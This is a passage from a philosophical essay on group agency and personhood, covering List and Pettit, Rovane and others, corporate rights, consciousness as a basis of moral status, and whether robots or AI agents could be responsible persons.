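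Rovane doesn't claim that very large groups really deliberate this way. The less a group's decisions resemble such a deliberation, the less reason there is to think the group is an agent. Many corporations that French would count as persons might therefore fail her test.

### Are there natural persons?

List and Pettit hold that group agents are real, and also that human beings are natural persons who remain individual agents whatever groups they join. Rovane argues that these claims don't fit together. Her argument can be set out in six steps:

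1. A group agent has thoughts and actions of its own, which belong to its own point of view.
2. These thoughts and actions take place in the brains and bodies of its members.
3. A particular thought or action belongs to only one point of view.
4. So when a member deliberates on the group's behalf, those thoughts are the group's and not hers.
5. So the point of view she has left is smaller than a whole human being's.
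6. So nature doesn't make each human being a single person. Agents of any size exist only through effort and will.

List and Pettit can't easily give up the first step. In *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, Pettit rejects both the view that talk of group agents is metaphorical and the view that their agency really belongs to particular individuals. In *Group Agency* (p. 197), he and List call it "little short of comic" to suppose that each of us contains several identities with voices of their own. Rovane replies that any laughter must be nervous, since their own arguments lead to this conclusion, and she is right that calling a view comic doesn't refute it.

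Their best reply is to deny the third step. Rovane spent departmental meetings weighing language requirements that she would have preferred to abolish. She explains that this was rational because she thought it better that the department exist, that it reason rather than vote, and that nobody dictate to it. But those are her own reasons, which suggests that she weighed the requirements from her own point of view while also taking part in the department's deliberation. Similarly, a judge who applies a law she dislikes is still one person, with one opinion about what the law should be and another about what it requires.

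Rovane could answer that the department's conclusion was still not her considered view of what students should do. That's true, but it could be her view of what the considerations under discussion supported. The scientists who left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience also make the third step doubtful. To decide to leave, they had to weigh their work on the bomb against their other beliefs, which would be strange if the work had never been theirs. Rovane discusses these scientists and objects that when people withdraw to avoid doing wrong themselves, the group often keeps behaving badly without them. This is a good reason to hold the group responsible too, as List and Pettit do, but it doesn't show that the scientists had no responsibility for their own contributions.

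The schoolgirl is a better example for Rovane, because people's lives can be divided in this way. Promising does make such divisions harder to maintain. If the girl promises her mother at breakfast that she will leave school by four, she can't excuse herself at six by saying that the girl at school never promised anything. Promises would be of little use if people could do this. But that is a reason for human beings to make themselves into single persons, and Rovane agrees that they often have such reasons.

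List and Pettit should probably concede that nature does not guarantee one person per body, since on a performative account human beings are persons because of abilities they develop. They can still call human beings natural persons if they mean only that most children grow into persons without anyone having to draw up a constitution for them, as the founders of a company must.

### The refund vote

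Suppose that in the refund case, Managers A and B vote against their own convictions to pay the customer, so that the airline's answers stay consistent. The five accounts differ on who the persons are.

| Account | Are the managers persons? | Is the airline a person? |
|---|---|---|
| List and Pettit | yes | yes, if it can owe the refund and answer for it |
| Frankfurt | yes | only if it cares which of its own motives moves it |
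| Dennett | yes, as nearly as anyone is | partly, with self-consciousness the main doubt |
| French | yes | yes, because it acted on its own policy |
| Rovane | yes, but perhaps not whole human beings | only if the managers deliberated as one |

This case supports French's account, since the airline's policy explains the payment better than the managers' opinions about refunds do. List and Pettit would also require the airline to be able to treat the customer's claim as a reason to pay.

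Frankfurt wrote about individuals, so applying his view to the airline means extending it. Consistency wouldn't be enough to make the airline a person, since a wanton can be perfectly consistent. But if the airline's bonus scheme rewards staff for refusing claims, and the board decides that the wish to save money must never determine whether a claim is valid, then the airline has something that functions like a second-order volition. Someone who thinks that caring about one's motives involves feeling something would still deny that the airline is a person.

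Dennett's conditions give a less definite result. The airline can reason, form views about what its customers believe, and tell them things through a spokesperson. But Dennett says that evaluating one's own desires requires conscious thought, and the only conscious thoughts in the boardroom seem to be the managers'. Since he treats personhood as a matter of degree, he could say that the airline comes close to being a person without deciding whether it is one.

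For Rovane, whether the airline is a person depends on how the managers reached their decision. If A and B just changed their votes to tidy up the record, the airline may have no point of view. If all three pooled what they knew and worked out what it implied, the airline is a person, and the reasoning that led to the vote was the airline's. There could then be four persons, as List and Pettit would also say, but Rovane would draw the boundaries between them differently. Suppose A had carelessly misread the customer's file. List and Pettit could blame A as well as the airline. Rovane would find this harder, because on her view the misreading may not have been A's. List and Pettit's answer seems better here, since A was the one who should have read the file properly.

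Hirvonen (2023) notes in *From Legal Fiction to Collective Agency* that French, Rovane, and List and Pettit all argue for group persons by appealing to collective rationality, shared purposes, group decision-making and social performances. Frankfurt's and Dennett's accounts have less in common with these, but all five accounts define a person by a set of functions rather than by rights and duties, and none requires a person to be human.

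These accounts differ mainly over whether being a person involves other people. Frankfurt's condition for personhood concerns an agent's relation to its own desires, and French's concerns a corporation's internal organisation. But the abilities that Dennett, Rovane, and List and Pettit describe are largely abilities to deal with others. Rovane also disagrees with the rest about where one person stops and another starts. The others assume that an ordinary adult is one person, but Rovane thinks this depends on how that adult deliberates.

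## What rights a person of this kind has

Rovane argued that List and Pettit can't consistently both count groups as real agents and treat human beings as natural persons. A similar tension arises over rights. If an airline is a person, it seems to follow that it has a person's rights, and companies have made this argument in court. In 2014 Seattle's city council decided to phase in a minimum wage of $15 an hour, more slowly for companies with fewer than 500 staff. Smith describes how McDonald's challenged the plan the next year as part of a group of franchises. The American constitution guarantees every person the equal protection of the laws, and McDonald's complained that the city was treating it worse than smaller corporate persons. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

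List and Pettit don't think that being a person brings equal rights. In *Group Agency* (p. 180), they give group persons a narrower range of rights than human beings have, although they hold groups fully responsible for their actions. Briggs (2012), in *The Normative Standing of Group Agents*, asks why groups should bear as much responsibility as individuals without having the same rights. This question concerns the rights and duties that go with being a person, rather than the functions that make something a person.

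One could remove the asymmetry by denying that organisations have duties as well as rights, or by giving them more rights. *The Ontological and Moral Status of Organizations* (2015) argues that only individual humans can have moral rights and duties, even if the best social science treats organisations as persons. *Should corporations have the right to vote* argues that if corporations meet Pettit's conditions for moral agency, a liberal democracy should let them vote. Someone who finds this absurd could conclude that corporations aren't moral agents.

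The asymmetry is less odd than it looks. A baby who falls into a swimming pool has a right to be rescued but no duty to rescue anyone else. Perhaps, conversely, a company can have responsibilities without all the rights. But this example shows only that rights and responsibilities can separate, so List and Pettit still have to explain why they do in the company's case.

### What institutions are for

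List and Pettit start from a view they call normative individualism. It holds that things can be good or bad only for individuals or, "more generally, sentient beings" (p. 182), so people should judge institutions by what they do for such beings. They think equal status for groups is very unlikely to serve individuals. Companies often have far more power than any one person, and they feel no anxiety and don't die of old age (p. 183). For example, an airline can spend ten years fighting a claim from a passenger who may run out of money or patience within a year.

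Smith objects that things can go well or badly for a group too, because it has goals. *The Economist* opposes capital punishment, so abolition anywhere is a success for the newspaper. List and Pettit need to say why this sort of success doesn't count. The table-tidying robot suggests an answer, since nobody thinks that a guest who lays a bottle on its side has wronged the robot. *The Economist* is much more sophisticated, but it isn't clear why sophistication alone would mean that frustrating its goals wrongs it.

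List and Pettit also point out that individuals create group agents and would hardly agree to give their creations equal status (p. 181). In a later reply to critics, they added that the interests of the individuals affected by a social arrangement should determine who gets which rights. Smith replies with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*. A woman, Greta, orders a digital copy of her mind to run her household. The copy believes it is Greta, is terrified, and has to work without sleep or company. It would be outrageous to say that Greta may decide what rights the copy has because she had it made for her own benefit.

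Smith is right about this, and parents who have a child to get help on the farm don't get to decide the child's rights either. But the copy appears to feel fear, and few people would say that an airline does. The story may therefore be disturbing because the copy can suffer, and if so, it is no reason to give an airline equal rights.

In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2015) concedes that the book asserted the difference in rights without fully defending it. His defence depends on what kind of rights are involved and on whether companies are conscious.

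### Derivative and non-derivative rights

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List first distinguishes legal rights from moral rights. People under a dictator have weaker legal rights than citizens of a liberal democracy, but they have the same moral rights, which the dictator ignores.

He then separates two things people might mean when they say that someone has a right. They might mean only that she has certain powers or permissions. Laukyte uses the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's classic division of rights into claims, privileges, powers and immunities. When Ana lends Ben her van, she has a claim to get it back. She also has the privilege of driving it to the beach when she isn't working, the power to sell it, and an immunity that prevents Ben from selling it without her permission. This list doesn't explain why Ana has these rights. When people speak of human rights, they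 also mean that something about the holder's status justifies the powers and permissions.

List calls a right non-derivative if its justification is that the holder matters in itself. A derivative right has a less direct justification, usually that it helps somebody else. One individual can have both, as a judge has a non-derivative right not to be tortured and a derivative right to send people to prison. List's own example of a holder of derivative rights is a university, which needs to hire staff, sign contracts and own buildings, and has the right to do so because society benefits from what universities do.

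List proposes that companies may have derivative rights but no others, with each right granted only if it would promote the interests of those who matter in themselves, meaning human beings and perhaps other living creatures. Gindis and Singer, in *The Corporate Baby in the Bathwater*, call for a principled way to give human persons priority over corporate ones without making corporations less effective or harming liberal democracy. List's proposal is a plausible candidate, since an effective economy serves people's interests.

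The proposal changes how one would argue about particular rights. In *Citizens United*, the US Supreme Court gave corporations fairly broad free speech rights, which they can exercise by spending money. List thinks that companies can have beliefs and goals, but that doesn't settle whether they should have this right. That depends on whether people are better off when companies spend money to express their views. A newspaper's right to publish probably passes this test easily, but a bank's right to spend without limit on an election may not.

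Smith also discusses Hobby Lobby, a company with about 21,000 employees. In 2014 the Supreme Court allowed it to refuse, on religious grounds, to pay for certain contraceptives in its employees' health insurance. On List's proposal, the company's own faith would not matter in itself. A legislator would compare how the exemption benefits the consciences of the company's owners with how it harms the employees.

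A derivative right can be strong enough to support a debt. Ben can owe £50 to a company itself, even when not paying would leave nobody worse off. The reason for having such debts is that people benefit from a general practice in which debts to companies are binding, and that practice would be nearly useless if debtors could refuse to pay whenever nobody would suffer.

Lovett and Riedener (2021), in *Group Agents and Moral Status*, agree that we can owe it to organisations to keep our promises, and add that we can owe them gratitude. They explain these duties by combining features of the members with features of the organisation, because they think neither is enough alone. Gratitude is harder for List to explain. If a lifeboat charity rescues Lena, she may think she owes it thanks, and not because thanking charities is a useful practice. List could say that she really owes thanks to the crew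 and the donors, but she may never find out who the donors were.

Lovett and Riedener deny that organisations have a right to vote. They imagine Goldman Sachs writing to an electoral commissioner to demand the vote for organisations as the next step after votes for women and the Voting Rights Act. One objection is that anyone who could afford to register ten companies would get ten extra votes. A more general objection is that voters may need both to matter in themselves and to be able to judge the issues. Young children matter in themselves but don't vote because they can't yet judge the issues. A company might be able to judge them but doesn't matter in itself, so being a moral agent would not be enough to give it the vote.

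### The argument for consciousness

List still has to show that companies don't matter in themselves. He argues by elimination:

1. If abilities as an agent gave a being its moral status, a company with all our abilities would have the same status as us.
2. It would not have the same status.
3. So some other feature explains the difference. All human beings must have it, some animals may have it, and companies must lack it.
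4. Being human is not a good candidate, because it is arbitrary and would exclude the great apes.
5. Phenomenal consciousness, or the potential for it, is a good candidate.
6. Companies have neither.
7. So companies have no non-derivative rights.

The second step assumes much of what the argument is supposed to establish. List offers it to readers who already find equal status for companies hard to accept, and readers who don't share that reaction won't accept the step.

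The fourth step is rather hasty. A defender of the human species could appeal to special ties among humans, like those among relatives, but these would explain only why humans owe one another more than they owe chimpanzees, not why a chimpanzee shouldn't matter at all.

Smith mainly objects to the fifth step. Perhaps only a conscious being can have a right not to be hurt, but it is less obvious why a being must have feelings to have a right to own property or speak freely. List needs a reason to think consciousness matters other than that it gives the answer he wants.

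Suppose an airline loses all its routes, but its workers find equally good jobs, its passengers fly with another airline and its shareholders get their money back. It is hard to say who this is bad for. But if Lena loses her home, that is bad for her, whether or not it affects anyone else. Someone who thinks frustrated goals are bad in themselves would still call the airline a victim, but would then have to say something similar about the robot and its bottles.

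Even if the fifth step is right, it shows only that consciousness is necessary for non-derivative rights, not that it is sufficient. List allows that some animals may fail to meet further conditions. He also extends the consciousness condition to include potential consciousness, which covers comatose patients who have some chance of waking up, and suggests that one could include past potential too. That would cover patients who will never wake, but it would apparently also cover the dead.

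### Could there be something it is like to be a company?

List agrees that companies are conscious in a functional sense, but whether organizations have any experiences is a separate question. The FBI can be aware of a clue, meaning that it holds the information and can report it and act on it. A university that closes for the holidays is in a way asleep, and a sudden scandal may wake it up.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that if minds are wholly physical, as materialism holds, the United States is probably conscious. On most views, whether it is conscious depends on a bridge principle, List's term for a principle that specifies the functional or physical conditions under which experience occurs. List considers several such principles.

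| Experience goes with | Would a company have it? | List's doubt |
|---|---|---|
| any agency or thinking | yes | simple robots would have it too |
| thoughts about one's own mental states | it could | most animals might lack it |
| a living brain with synchronised activity | no | activity is also synchronised in seizures, when people lose consciousness |
| a central workspace that shares information | it could | this explains access to information, but not experience |
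| highly integrated information | probably not | the theory is still controversial |

List relies on integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his collaborators developed. It holds that a physical system is conscious to the degree that it integrates information. A company integrates some information, but the theory implies that it is not conscious. According to the theory, when one system contains another, only the more integrated of the two is conscious, and a human brain is far more integrated than a company.

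*What it might be like to be a group agent* replies that List rejects group consciousness too quickly, since a group could in principle integrate information to the degree consciousness requires. List agrees that an extraordinary group, very unlike a real company, might do so. An example is the huge population in a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, where each member imitates one brain cell and exchanges signals with the others.

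Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz found that people were much less willing to attribute feelings than intentions to groups, but a later study by Bryce Huebner and colleagues suggested that this difference varies between cultures. Intuition therefore doesn't settle whether groups have feelings, and List's sixth step is likely but not certain. If it is false, dissolving a company might wrong the company itself, and List accepts that such a company would be a candidate for non-derivative rights.

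### Infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities

A newborn isn't yet a person on List and Pettit's account, and neither is a woman whose cognitive disability is so severe that she will never understand what a claim is. Most people with cognitive disabilities do count as persons. A man with Down's syndrome who promises to feed his neighbour's cat, remembers to do it, and apologises when he is late does everything the account requires.

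List and Pettit have a partial answer about children. As Smith notes, they describe some agents as "responsibilizable" (p. 169), which means roughly that others can help to make them responsible by treating them as if they already were. A father may tell his four-year-old son that he promised to share the swing, before the boy quite understands what a promise is. This is one way children learn to be responsible, but the answer doesn't cover the woman who will never learn.

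If a human being's impairments keep her from being a person in List and Pettit's sense, her protection has to come from her moral status. She meets List's condition for moral status because she has experiences, and he assumes that people with such impairments have rights and matter in themselves. On this view, nobody may kill her for convenience, although a court may dissolve an airline for reasons not much weightier than that. The airline is a person in that sense, so being one is neither necessary nor sufficient for mattering in oneself.

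This only partly answers the worry about how others should treat her. If consciousness alone determined how much she matters, a dog with an equally rich range of experiences would matter just as much, and most people don't believe this. List could add a condition that raises her status above the dog's. But a condition based on what agents can do would probably exclude her, and he has already rejected being human as an arbitrary condition. He doesn't say how he would resolve this.

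The separation also makes the word "person" awkward to use. The constitutional clause that McDonald's relied on protects "any person". A judge who read these words in List and Pettit's sense would protect McDonald's but not the disabled woman. Nobody recommends this reading, but it shows how badly their definition fits one of the word's most important uses. List later used the word differently. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* defines a moral person as something that matters in itself, and companies don't fully qualify. This doesn't contradict the book, which counts companies as persons under a different definition.

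The word "person" still identifies those who can take part in mutual obligation. Whether a being is a person also affects how we should treat it, even if it matters either way. Lena can make up her own mind about an operation and answer for her decision, so the surgeon needs her consent, and she can insist that others respect her choice. A baby matters too but can't make or insist on such a choice, so the surgeon asks the parents and considers what would be best for the child.

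### Respect for something one can buy

List and Pettit say persons show one another respect when they influence one another only in permissible ways (p. 178). Kusch thinks this idea of respect is ambiguous. Investors buy and sell companies, but "we find it unacceptable to enslave individual agents". If people can own a company, respect for it can hardly be the same as the respect we owe one another.

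The comparison with slavery is not quite fair. When an airline gets new owners, it keeps its debts, and a passenger owed a refund can still claim it from the airline. Smith suggests that ownership may be a component of the company, so that a sale changes only one of its parts. Shareholders' votes are also part of how a company makes up its mind, so a new majority is a bit like a change of mind. A slave's owner, by contrast, overrules a mind that the slave already has.

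Kusch's objection is stronger in two other cases. A parent company can order a subsidiary to act against the judgement of the subsidiary's board, which looks more like domination. People can also close a company down. On List and Pettit's view, even a company that argued eloquently for its own survival would have no right to survive unless its survival served somebody.

In an earlier article that Smith quotes, Pettit divides respect into two parts: people should not have control over one another, and they should be disposed to deal with one another by giving reasons. Customers can show a company the second kind of respect by listening to its explanations and keeping their contracts with it. But a company is entitled to freedom from others' control only as far as this benefits individuals, while human beings are entitled to both kinds of respect. So Kusch is right that we don't owe companies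 the respect that we owe human beings. List and Pettit have to accept that being a person in their sense doesn't by itself protect anyone from slavery.

Smith uses the performative account to argue that persons have whatever rights they need to take part in the practice of mutual obligation. These include rights to speak, to own property and to make contracts, but possibly not a right to family life. Persons also need protection from anyone who could dominate them. Companies are usually stronger than individuals, so individuals need more protection and have more rights. Sometimes the company needs more protection, as when a small business faces a president who wants to silence it.

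This explains the difference in rights without mentioning consciousness, and it fits List and Pettit's concern about corporate power. But Smith says her argument shows only that those who take these rights away also take away the ability to act as a person, not that anybody ought to protect a particular person. She thinks there is a reason to protect that ability in companies if there is value in dealing with them and holding them responsible. If that value is ultimately to human beings, the company's rights are derivative again. Infants would also get no rights from this argument, though Smith suggests other moral duties may protect them.

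### Briggs on interests

Briggs proposes a definition based on interests, on which a person is, in the words that Smith quotes, "the kind of creature for which things can go well or badly". Briggs adds that there is no point in giving rights to something that can't benefit from them. This definition includes newborns and people with the most severe disabilities without making a special exception for them. It also includes dogs, which can't owe anyone anything, so it works better as an account of who should have rights than of who can take part in mutual obligation.

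The proposal doesn't clearly exclude companies, as Briggs recognises. A company might have an interest in speaking freely, or in getting the same treatment as its competitors. If pain is a functional state, it isn't obvious that no group could be in pain.

The answer then depends on which interests count. If every goal creates an interest, the table-tidying robot has an interest in keeping bottles upright. If an interest counts only when its holder can feel something, Briggs's proposal becomes very similar to List's. One could instead require that the holder care about its goals the way Frankfurt's unwilling addict cares about his desires. That would exclude the robot without mentioning consciousness, but it would also exclude newborns.

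### Where an intrinsic property comes back in

List's condition brings back something like the intrinsicist view that he and Pettit rejected. Suppose, improbably, that two airlines keep their promises and answer complaints equally well, but only one has experiences. Both are persons on List and Pettit's account. Under List's condition, only the conscious one could have non-derivative rights, though nothing it does would show the difference.

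List doesn't think that experience is a functional property. He accepts that one can imagine, without contradiction, a being that functions exactly like a human and experiences nothing. He leaves open whether experience follows necessarily from how a system functions or accompanies it only because of a law of nature. He doesn't require any particular material, since he thinks a computer built like a brain might be conscious. But consciousness, as he understands it, depends on what goes on inside a thing, and good performance and recognition by others can't replace it.

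List includes the intrinsic property in his account of moral status and leaves his definition of a person unchanged. The two are consistent, because being able to owe a refund is different from being able to suffer. But intrinsicists care about the word "person" largely because they want to explain why killing or enslaving someone is wrong, and List's explanation of this also relies on an inner feature. A follower of Boethius would agree with him that some inner feature is needed, but would disagree about which one and about whether to call those who have it persons.

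Smith asks why consciousness should matter so much for rights and not at all for responsibility. List and Pettit can answer that an airline doesn't need feelings to understand a complaint and pay what it owes. But on the view that only something with feelings can be blamed, responsibility would require consciousness too, and companies would have neither moral duties nor non-derivative rights.

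## The argument that an artificial agent could be a person

If an airline can owe a refund without feeling anything, perhaps a machine can too. In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit were willing to accept a robot as a person if it could engage with people on the basis of shared obligations. Later writers have developed this remark into an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent is a person if it has a certain bundle of functions, meaning the abilities to owe things knowingly and to make and answer claims.
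2. These functions can exist in different materials.
3. Some organised groups already have them, although no group is a human being.
4. So nothing in principle prevents an artificial agent from being a person.

Suppose a future robot runs a delivery service and borrows Ana's van until noon on Saturday, as Ben did. The robot understands that it owes her the van, treats this as a reason to return the van, and complains if she misled it about the brakes. By the first premise, the robot is as much a person as Ben.

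The conclusion is weaker than it may sound. People can make mousetraps out of many materials, but not all, and the second premise leaves open whether electronics can perform the functions that make something a person. The third premise is meant to help by showing that these functions already exist outside the individual human body, but how much it helps depends on where groups get them from.

### Laukyte's four conditions

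Laukyte argues that it would be inconsistent to recognise companies as holders of rights but not artificial agents that resemble them in the relevant ways. She sets four conditions: the agent must be rational, interact with others, be fit to be held responsible, and be a person.

The table-tidying robot already meets the low standard for rationality. Interaction means that what the agent does affects others. Once it can help or harm them, people can ask who deserves the benefit and who is to blame for the harm, though interaction doesn't settle who is responsible. Laukyte thinks any agent will inevitably interact with others, so this condition excludes almost no agents.

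To answer it, she uses List and Pettit's requirements of a morally significant choice, moral judgement and control. A military robot that comes across a child soldier about to shoot at civilians faces a morally significant choice, even if its program takes no account of morality. She argues that the robot could also control what it does, because having designers doesn't take away a machine's control, just as having neurons doesn't take away a person's. That comparison is shaky, since Lena's neurons are part of Lena and a robot's designers are not part of the robot. List offers a better comparison with parents, who do a great deal to shape their children but normally aren't responsible for what those children do as adults.

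Moral judgement is the hardest requirement for a machine to meet, as Laukyte admits. She suggests that robots might learn by watching how people behave, but grants that such a robot may not understand what is right about the behaviour it copies, in which case it hasn't met the requirement. A robot that has only learned to return vans at the agreed time won't know what to do when Ana rings to say that her daughter is ill and she needs the van now. Laukyte adds that nothing in a machine's programming rules out its learning to reason about such things, which is probably true but mostly restates the conclusion.

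### A Turing test for persons

Laukyte adopts the performative conception for her last condition. She calls it a kind of Turing test, since both test for something intangible by checking what a candidate can do. She notes that others have proposed similar tests for intelligence and consciousness, and thinks that something with personhood, intelligence or consciousness could hardly lack the other two. If an airline is a person but has no experiences, it is a counterexample.

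The comparison also invites the objection that an imitation of a person isn't a person. Turing's test is a typed conversation, and a machine might pass it by writing "I promise" in the right places without being able to make a promise, just as an actor can play a surgeon without being able to operate.

List considers a similar charge against language models, that they are "stochastic parrots", which produce statistically likely words with no beliefs behind them. He borrows his reply from Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that a system trained only to predict words might acquire beliefs as a by-product, because an accurate picture of the world would help it predict, much as accurate beliefs help people get from Prague to Toronto. Finding out whether a particular system has beliefs then requires investigating that system. Even if it has beliefs of this kind, they fall far short of an understanding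 of its obligations.

It is hard to keep up an imitation of promising without actually promising. Ana can lend the robot her van and see whether the robot returns it, or tell it on Saturday morning that two o'clock will do after all and see whether it adjusts. If the robot handles such changes year after year, explains its mistakes truthfully and makes up for them, it is difficult to say what it is only pretending to do. A critic could object that the robot understands nothing because understanding requires experience. But by that standard an airline doesn't understand its promises either, unless its members do the understanding for it.

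### Borrowed understanding

List views a company as an artificial intelligence running on people, and concludes that if some companies are responsible for what they do, responsible AI already exists. This view has a precedent in the work of the logician Rohit Parikh, who used "social software" to mean voting systems and other procedures that work rather like programs.

The conclusion that companies can be responsible gives us no reason to think that robots could be. Bats are mammals and can fly, but that is no reason to think that whales could. The argument for responsible robots depends on whether an electronic system could have the feature that makes companies responsible.

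Perhaps an artificial agent could not be a person. A chess club can promise to pay for a hall because its members know what a promise is, but a machine has no members to provide that understanding. List accepts that a machine would need some other mechanism.

He describes two ways engineers might try to build one. They could program moral rules into the system, or they could train it on many examples of moral decisions, much as systems learn to read chest X-rays from images paired with diagnoses. Explicit rules make it easier to check in advance that the system will comply, but nobody has managed to write morality down as a complete set of rules. Training may come closer to human judgement but is harder to check. Either method might produce a car that swerves to avoid a child and damages a parked car's mirror, but it isn't obvious that either would produce a car that could discuss whether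 it had done the right thing, as being conversable requires.

The objection therefore partly succeeds. Companies show that a person needn't have a single body or brain, but not that a person could exist with no human understanding inside it, so for machines the argument has to rely on the second premise.

Getting one's understanding from others isn't a problem in itself, though. Children learn what promises are from other people, and the understanding then becomes their own, whereas a company always relies on its members' understanding. A machine that learned about promises from people would be more like a child than a company in this respect.

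### Ann, Beth and the robot

List argues that a machine's designer, owner and operator are responsible only for their own part in designing, authorising or operating it, which may not cover everything it does. He is answering the objection that, because nearly every machine has such people behind it, whatever it does is really their doing. He gives the same reply about a company's members. A referee pointed out that he has no theorem to support this claim about machines, whereas the theorem on voting helps to show that a company's views aren't simply its members' views. List answers that the argument about companies needed a theorem because the members' attitudes determine the company's views. A machine's designers influence its views, but nobody's attitudes determine them. For example, the delivery robot may know that a road is closed when none of its designers has heard of the road.

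In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä raise a different objection to treating designed agents as responsible. They observe that critics usually name some ability that robots lack, and engineers then promise to build it into the next model. So they grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers have built in everything, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on one's values. They argue that the robot may still not be responsible, because its makers engineered these features into it.

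The philosopher Alfred Mele describes two equally talented philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Beth has thought carefully about her life and values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he secretly hires brainwashers to replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and, on reflection, approves of her new life just as fully. Mele judges that Ann is autonomous, meaning that she governs herself, but Beth is not. Since their present psychology is the same in every relevant way, autonomy must depend partly on how people came by their values.

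On Mele's account, a value isn't authentically someone's own if they can't get rid of it or greatly weaken it, unless they arranged this themselves. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are bound to have such values. Even a robot that learns from experience needs an aim, such as a reward function, which scores its results. Somebody has to program that aim, and the robot apparently can't give it up. Hakli and Mäkelä contrast the robot with a soldier's son who takes on his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After some years of killing, he has a crisis, abandons nearly everything he believed in, and becomes a peace activist.

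The contrast is less sharp than it looks. To condemn his old values, the mercenary needed some value that he still held, perhaps a horror of suffering, and he probably neither chose that value nor could have given it up. The contrast can't rest on his having got it from evolution or his upbringing instead of an engineer, because Hakli and Mäkelä accept that compulsion needn't come from another agent. They say that what matters is the kind of process that formed someone's character, but they don't explain what makes an ordinary childhood the right kind. A score used in training also needn't become what the trained system wants, just as pupils needn't end up wanting whatever their exams rewarded.

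Beth's case is also persuasive largely because the dean overrode values she already had, and a new robot has none to override. Mele anticipates this reply and says that if a devil created a being with values it couldn't shed, those values would be compelled too, but that is much less obvious than his verdict on Beth. And even Beth can owe people things. If she promises to read a student's thesis by Friday and doesn't bother, the student can fairly complain. So Beth may lack autonomy in Mele's sense and still be a person in List and Pettit's.

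In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen replies to Hakli and Mäkelä that all the mainstream theories of responsibility allow designed agents to be responsible, although some theories would make such agents much harder to design than others.

Hakli and Mäkelä don't think companies are responsible in their own right either. A company's members give it its purpose and keep control of whatever they do on its behalf. A robot is a slightly better candidate for responsibility, because at some point it can act without continuous human control, and a group never can. Anyone who accepts their reasoning should therefore reject the third premise too.

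Some writers have suggested that robots could at least share responsibility as parts of a group of people and machines. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) reply in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* that if a robot can't be a moral agent, it can't be partly responsible. This seems right. If Air Canada's chatbot couldn't judge what it was telling Moffatt, it deserved no more of the blame than the airline's printers would for a misleading leaflet, though the airline could still be to blame.

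### Control without a say in one's past

In his work on free will, List applies his test of control to machines. As with the airline, the test is whether the agent's own intentions make the difference to what it does, however it came to have them. Suppose the robot intends to return Ana's van. It would find another way if the usual road were closed, and it would keep the van if it didn't have that intention. The intention therefore explains the return better than a list of which circuits switched on, since many different circuit patterns could have carried the same intention.

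List also requires that the agent could have done something else, which sounds impossible for a machine whose program fixes every step. He replies that this depends on the level at which the machine is described. Only one thing can happen next given the exact state of its circuits, but several things can happen given only its beliefs and goals, and he thinks this second sense of "can" is the one that matters for choice. A sceptic may say that the extra possibilities appear only because the description leaves things out. But economists and historians describe people in the same way, so the sceptic will have trouble saying that people have choices and machines don't.

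List would not attribute free will to a chess computer. One can describe it as choosing the move it rates highest, but describing it as following a rule that assigns a next position to each position on the board works just as well and is arguably simpler. He would attribute free will to a system so complex that it is practically infeasible to explain it without referring to choices. Oddly, this means a machine might seem to lose its free will when somebody finds a better way to explain it. List can reply that explanations are only evidence of free will, as he says they are of agency, and that people had been wrong about the machine.

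List rejects the idea that free will requires control over everything that shaped one's character. A judge in a case about a broken contract doesn't require such control. But the brainwashed Beth apparently meets all of List's conditions, and Hakli and Mäkelä could take this as a reason to think the conditions are too weak. List uses his information condition to excuse victims of brainwashing, but it wouldn't excuse Beth, because she doesn't lack information. He would have to add a condition about her past or accept that she is responsible.

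*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that List's conditions are necessary but not sufficient. It holds that free will in a strong sense requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values, which requires consciousness and emotions such as resentment. The mercenary had that ability, but many people never revise their ultimate goals and can still owe one another money.

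The psychologist Frank Martela found that two agents built on language models met all three conditions for free will, according to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*. List thinks that free will is only one of the things responsibility requires, and that animals may have it without being responsible for anything. So Martela's result doesn't show whether the two agents could make moral judgements.

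### What a fine does to a machine

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that we can't hold a machine responsible because we can't punish it. According to Hakli and Mäkelä, he reasons that robots can't suffer, and that holding someone responsible requires reward and punishment to be at least conceptually possible.

Companies apparently can't suffer either, but courts fine them. List proposes that a machine, or the people who legally represent it, should have assets or insurance to pay fines and compensation. Compensation is the simpler case, because the money for Ana's dented van helps her whoever pays it. A fine could also deter the delivery robot if the robot needs money for its own purposes and plans ahead. Otherwise, the fine affects only the robot's owner. Someone who thinks punishment should make a wrongdoer suffer will find fines for robots pointless, but should think the same about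 fines for companies.

Someone can be responsible for a wrong even if nobody can punish them for it. A dying man who cheats his sister out of her inheritance is to blame, even if he will be dead before anyone can punish him. While he lives, he can understand her complaint and admit that she is right. A robot that could do this would be answerable to the person it wronged in the way List and Pettit's account requires, whether or not a penalty would hurt it.

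### Licensing dangerous machines

List wants society to act before philosophers settle these questions. He would extend his licensing rule for powerful organisations to autonomous systems in high-stakes settings, and let human representatives take over full responsibility for a system that isn't fit to bear it. He wants to stop people from handing over risky decisions and then escaping liability because "the algorithm did it". He also recommends what Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka call an ethical black box, which would record a robot's internal states as a flight recorder does for an aircraft. Where engineers can't build a responsible system, the owners or operators could be strictly liable, so they would pay for any harm their system did even if they had taken every care. Food companies already work under rules of this kind.

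Da Silva, in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, thinks both options are bad. Building a moral agent may be impossible, and people would lose a great deal while waiting for one. Doctors often misdiagnose patients, and a system that did so less often would be valuable even if it had no idea of right and wrong. Regulators could check how well it performed and withdraw it if it became dangerous.

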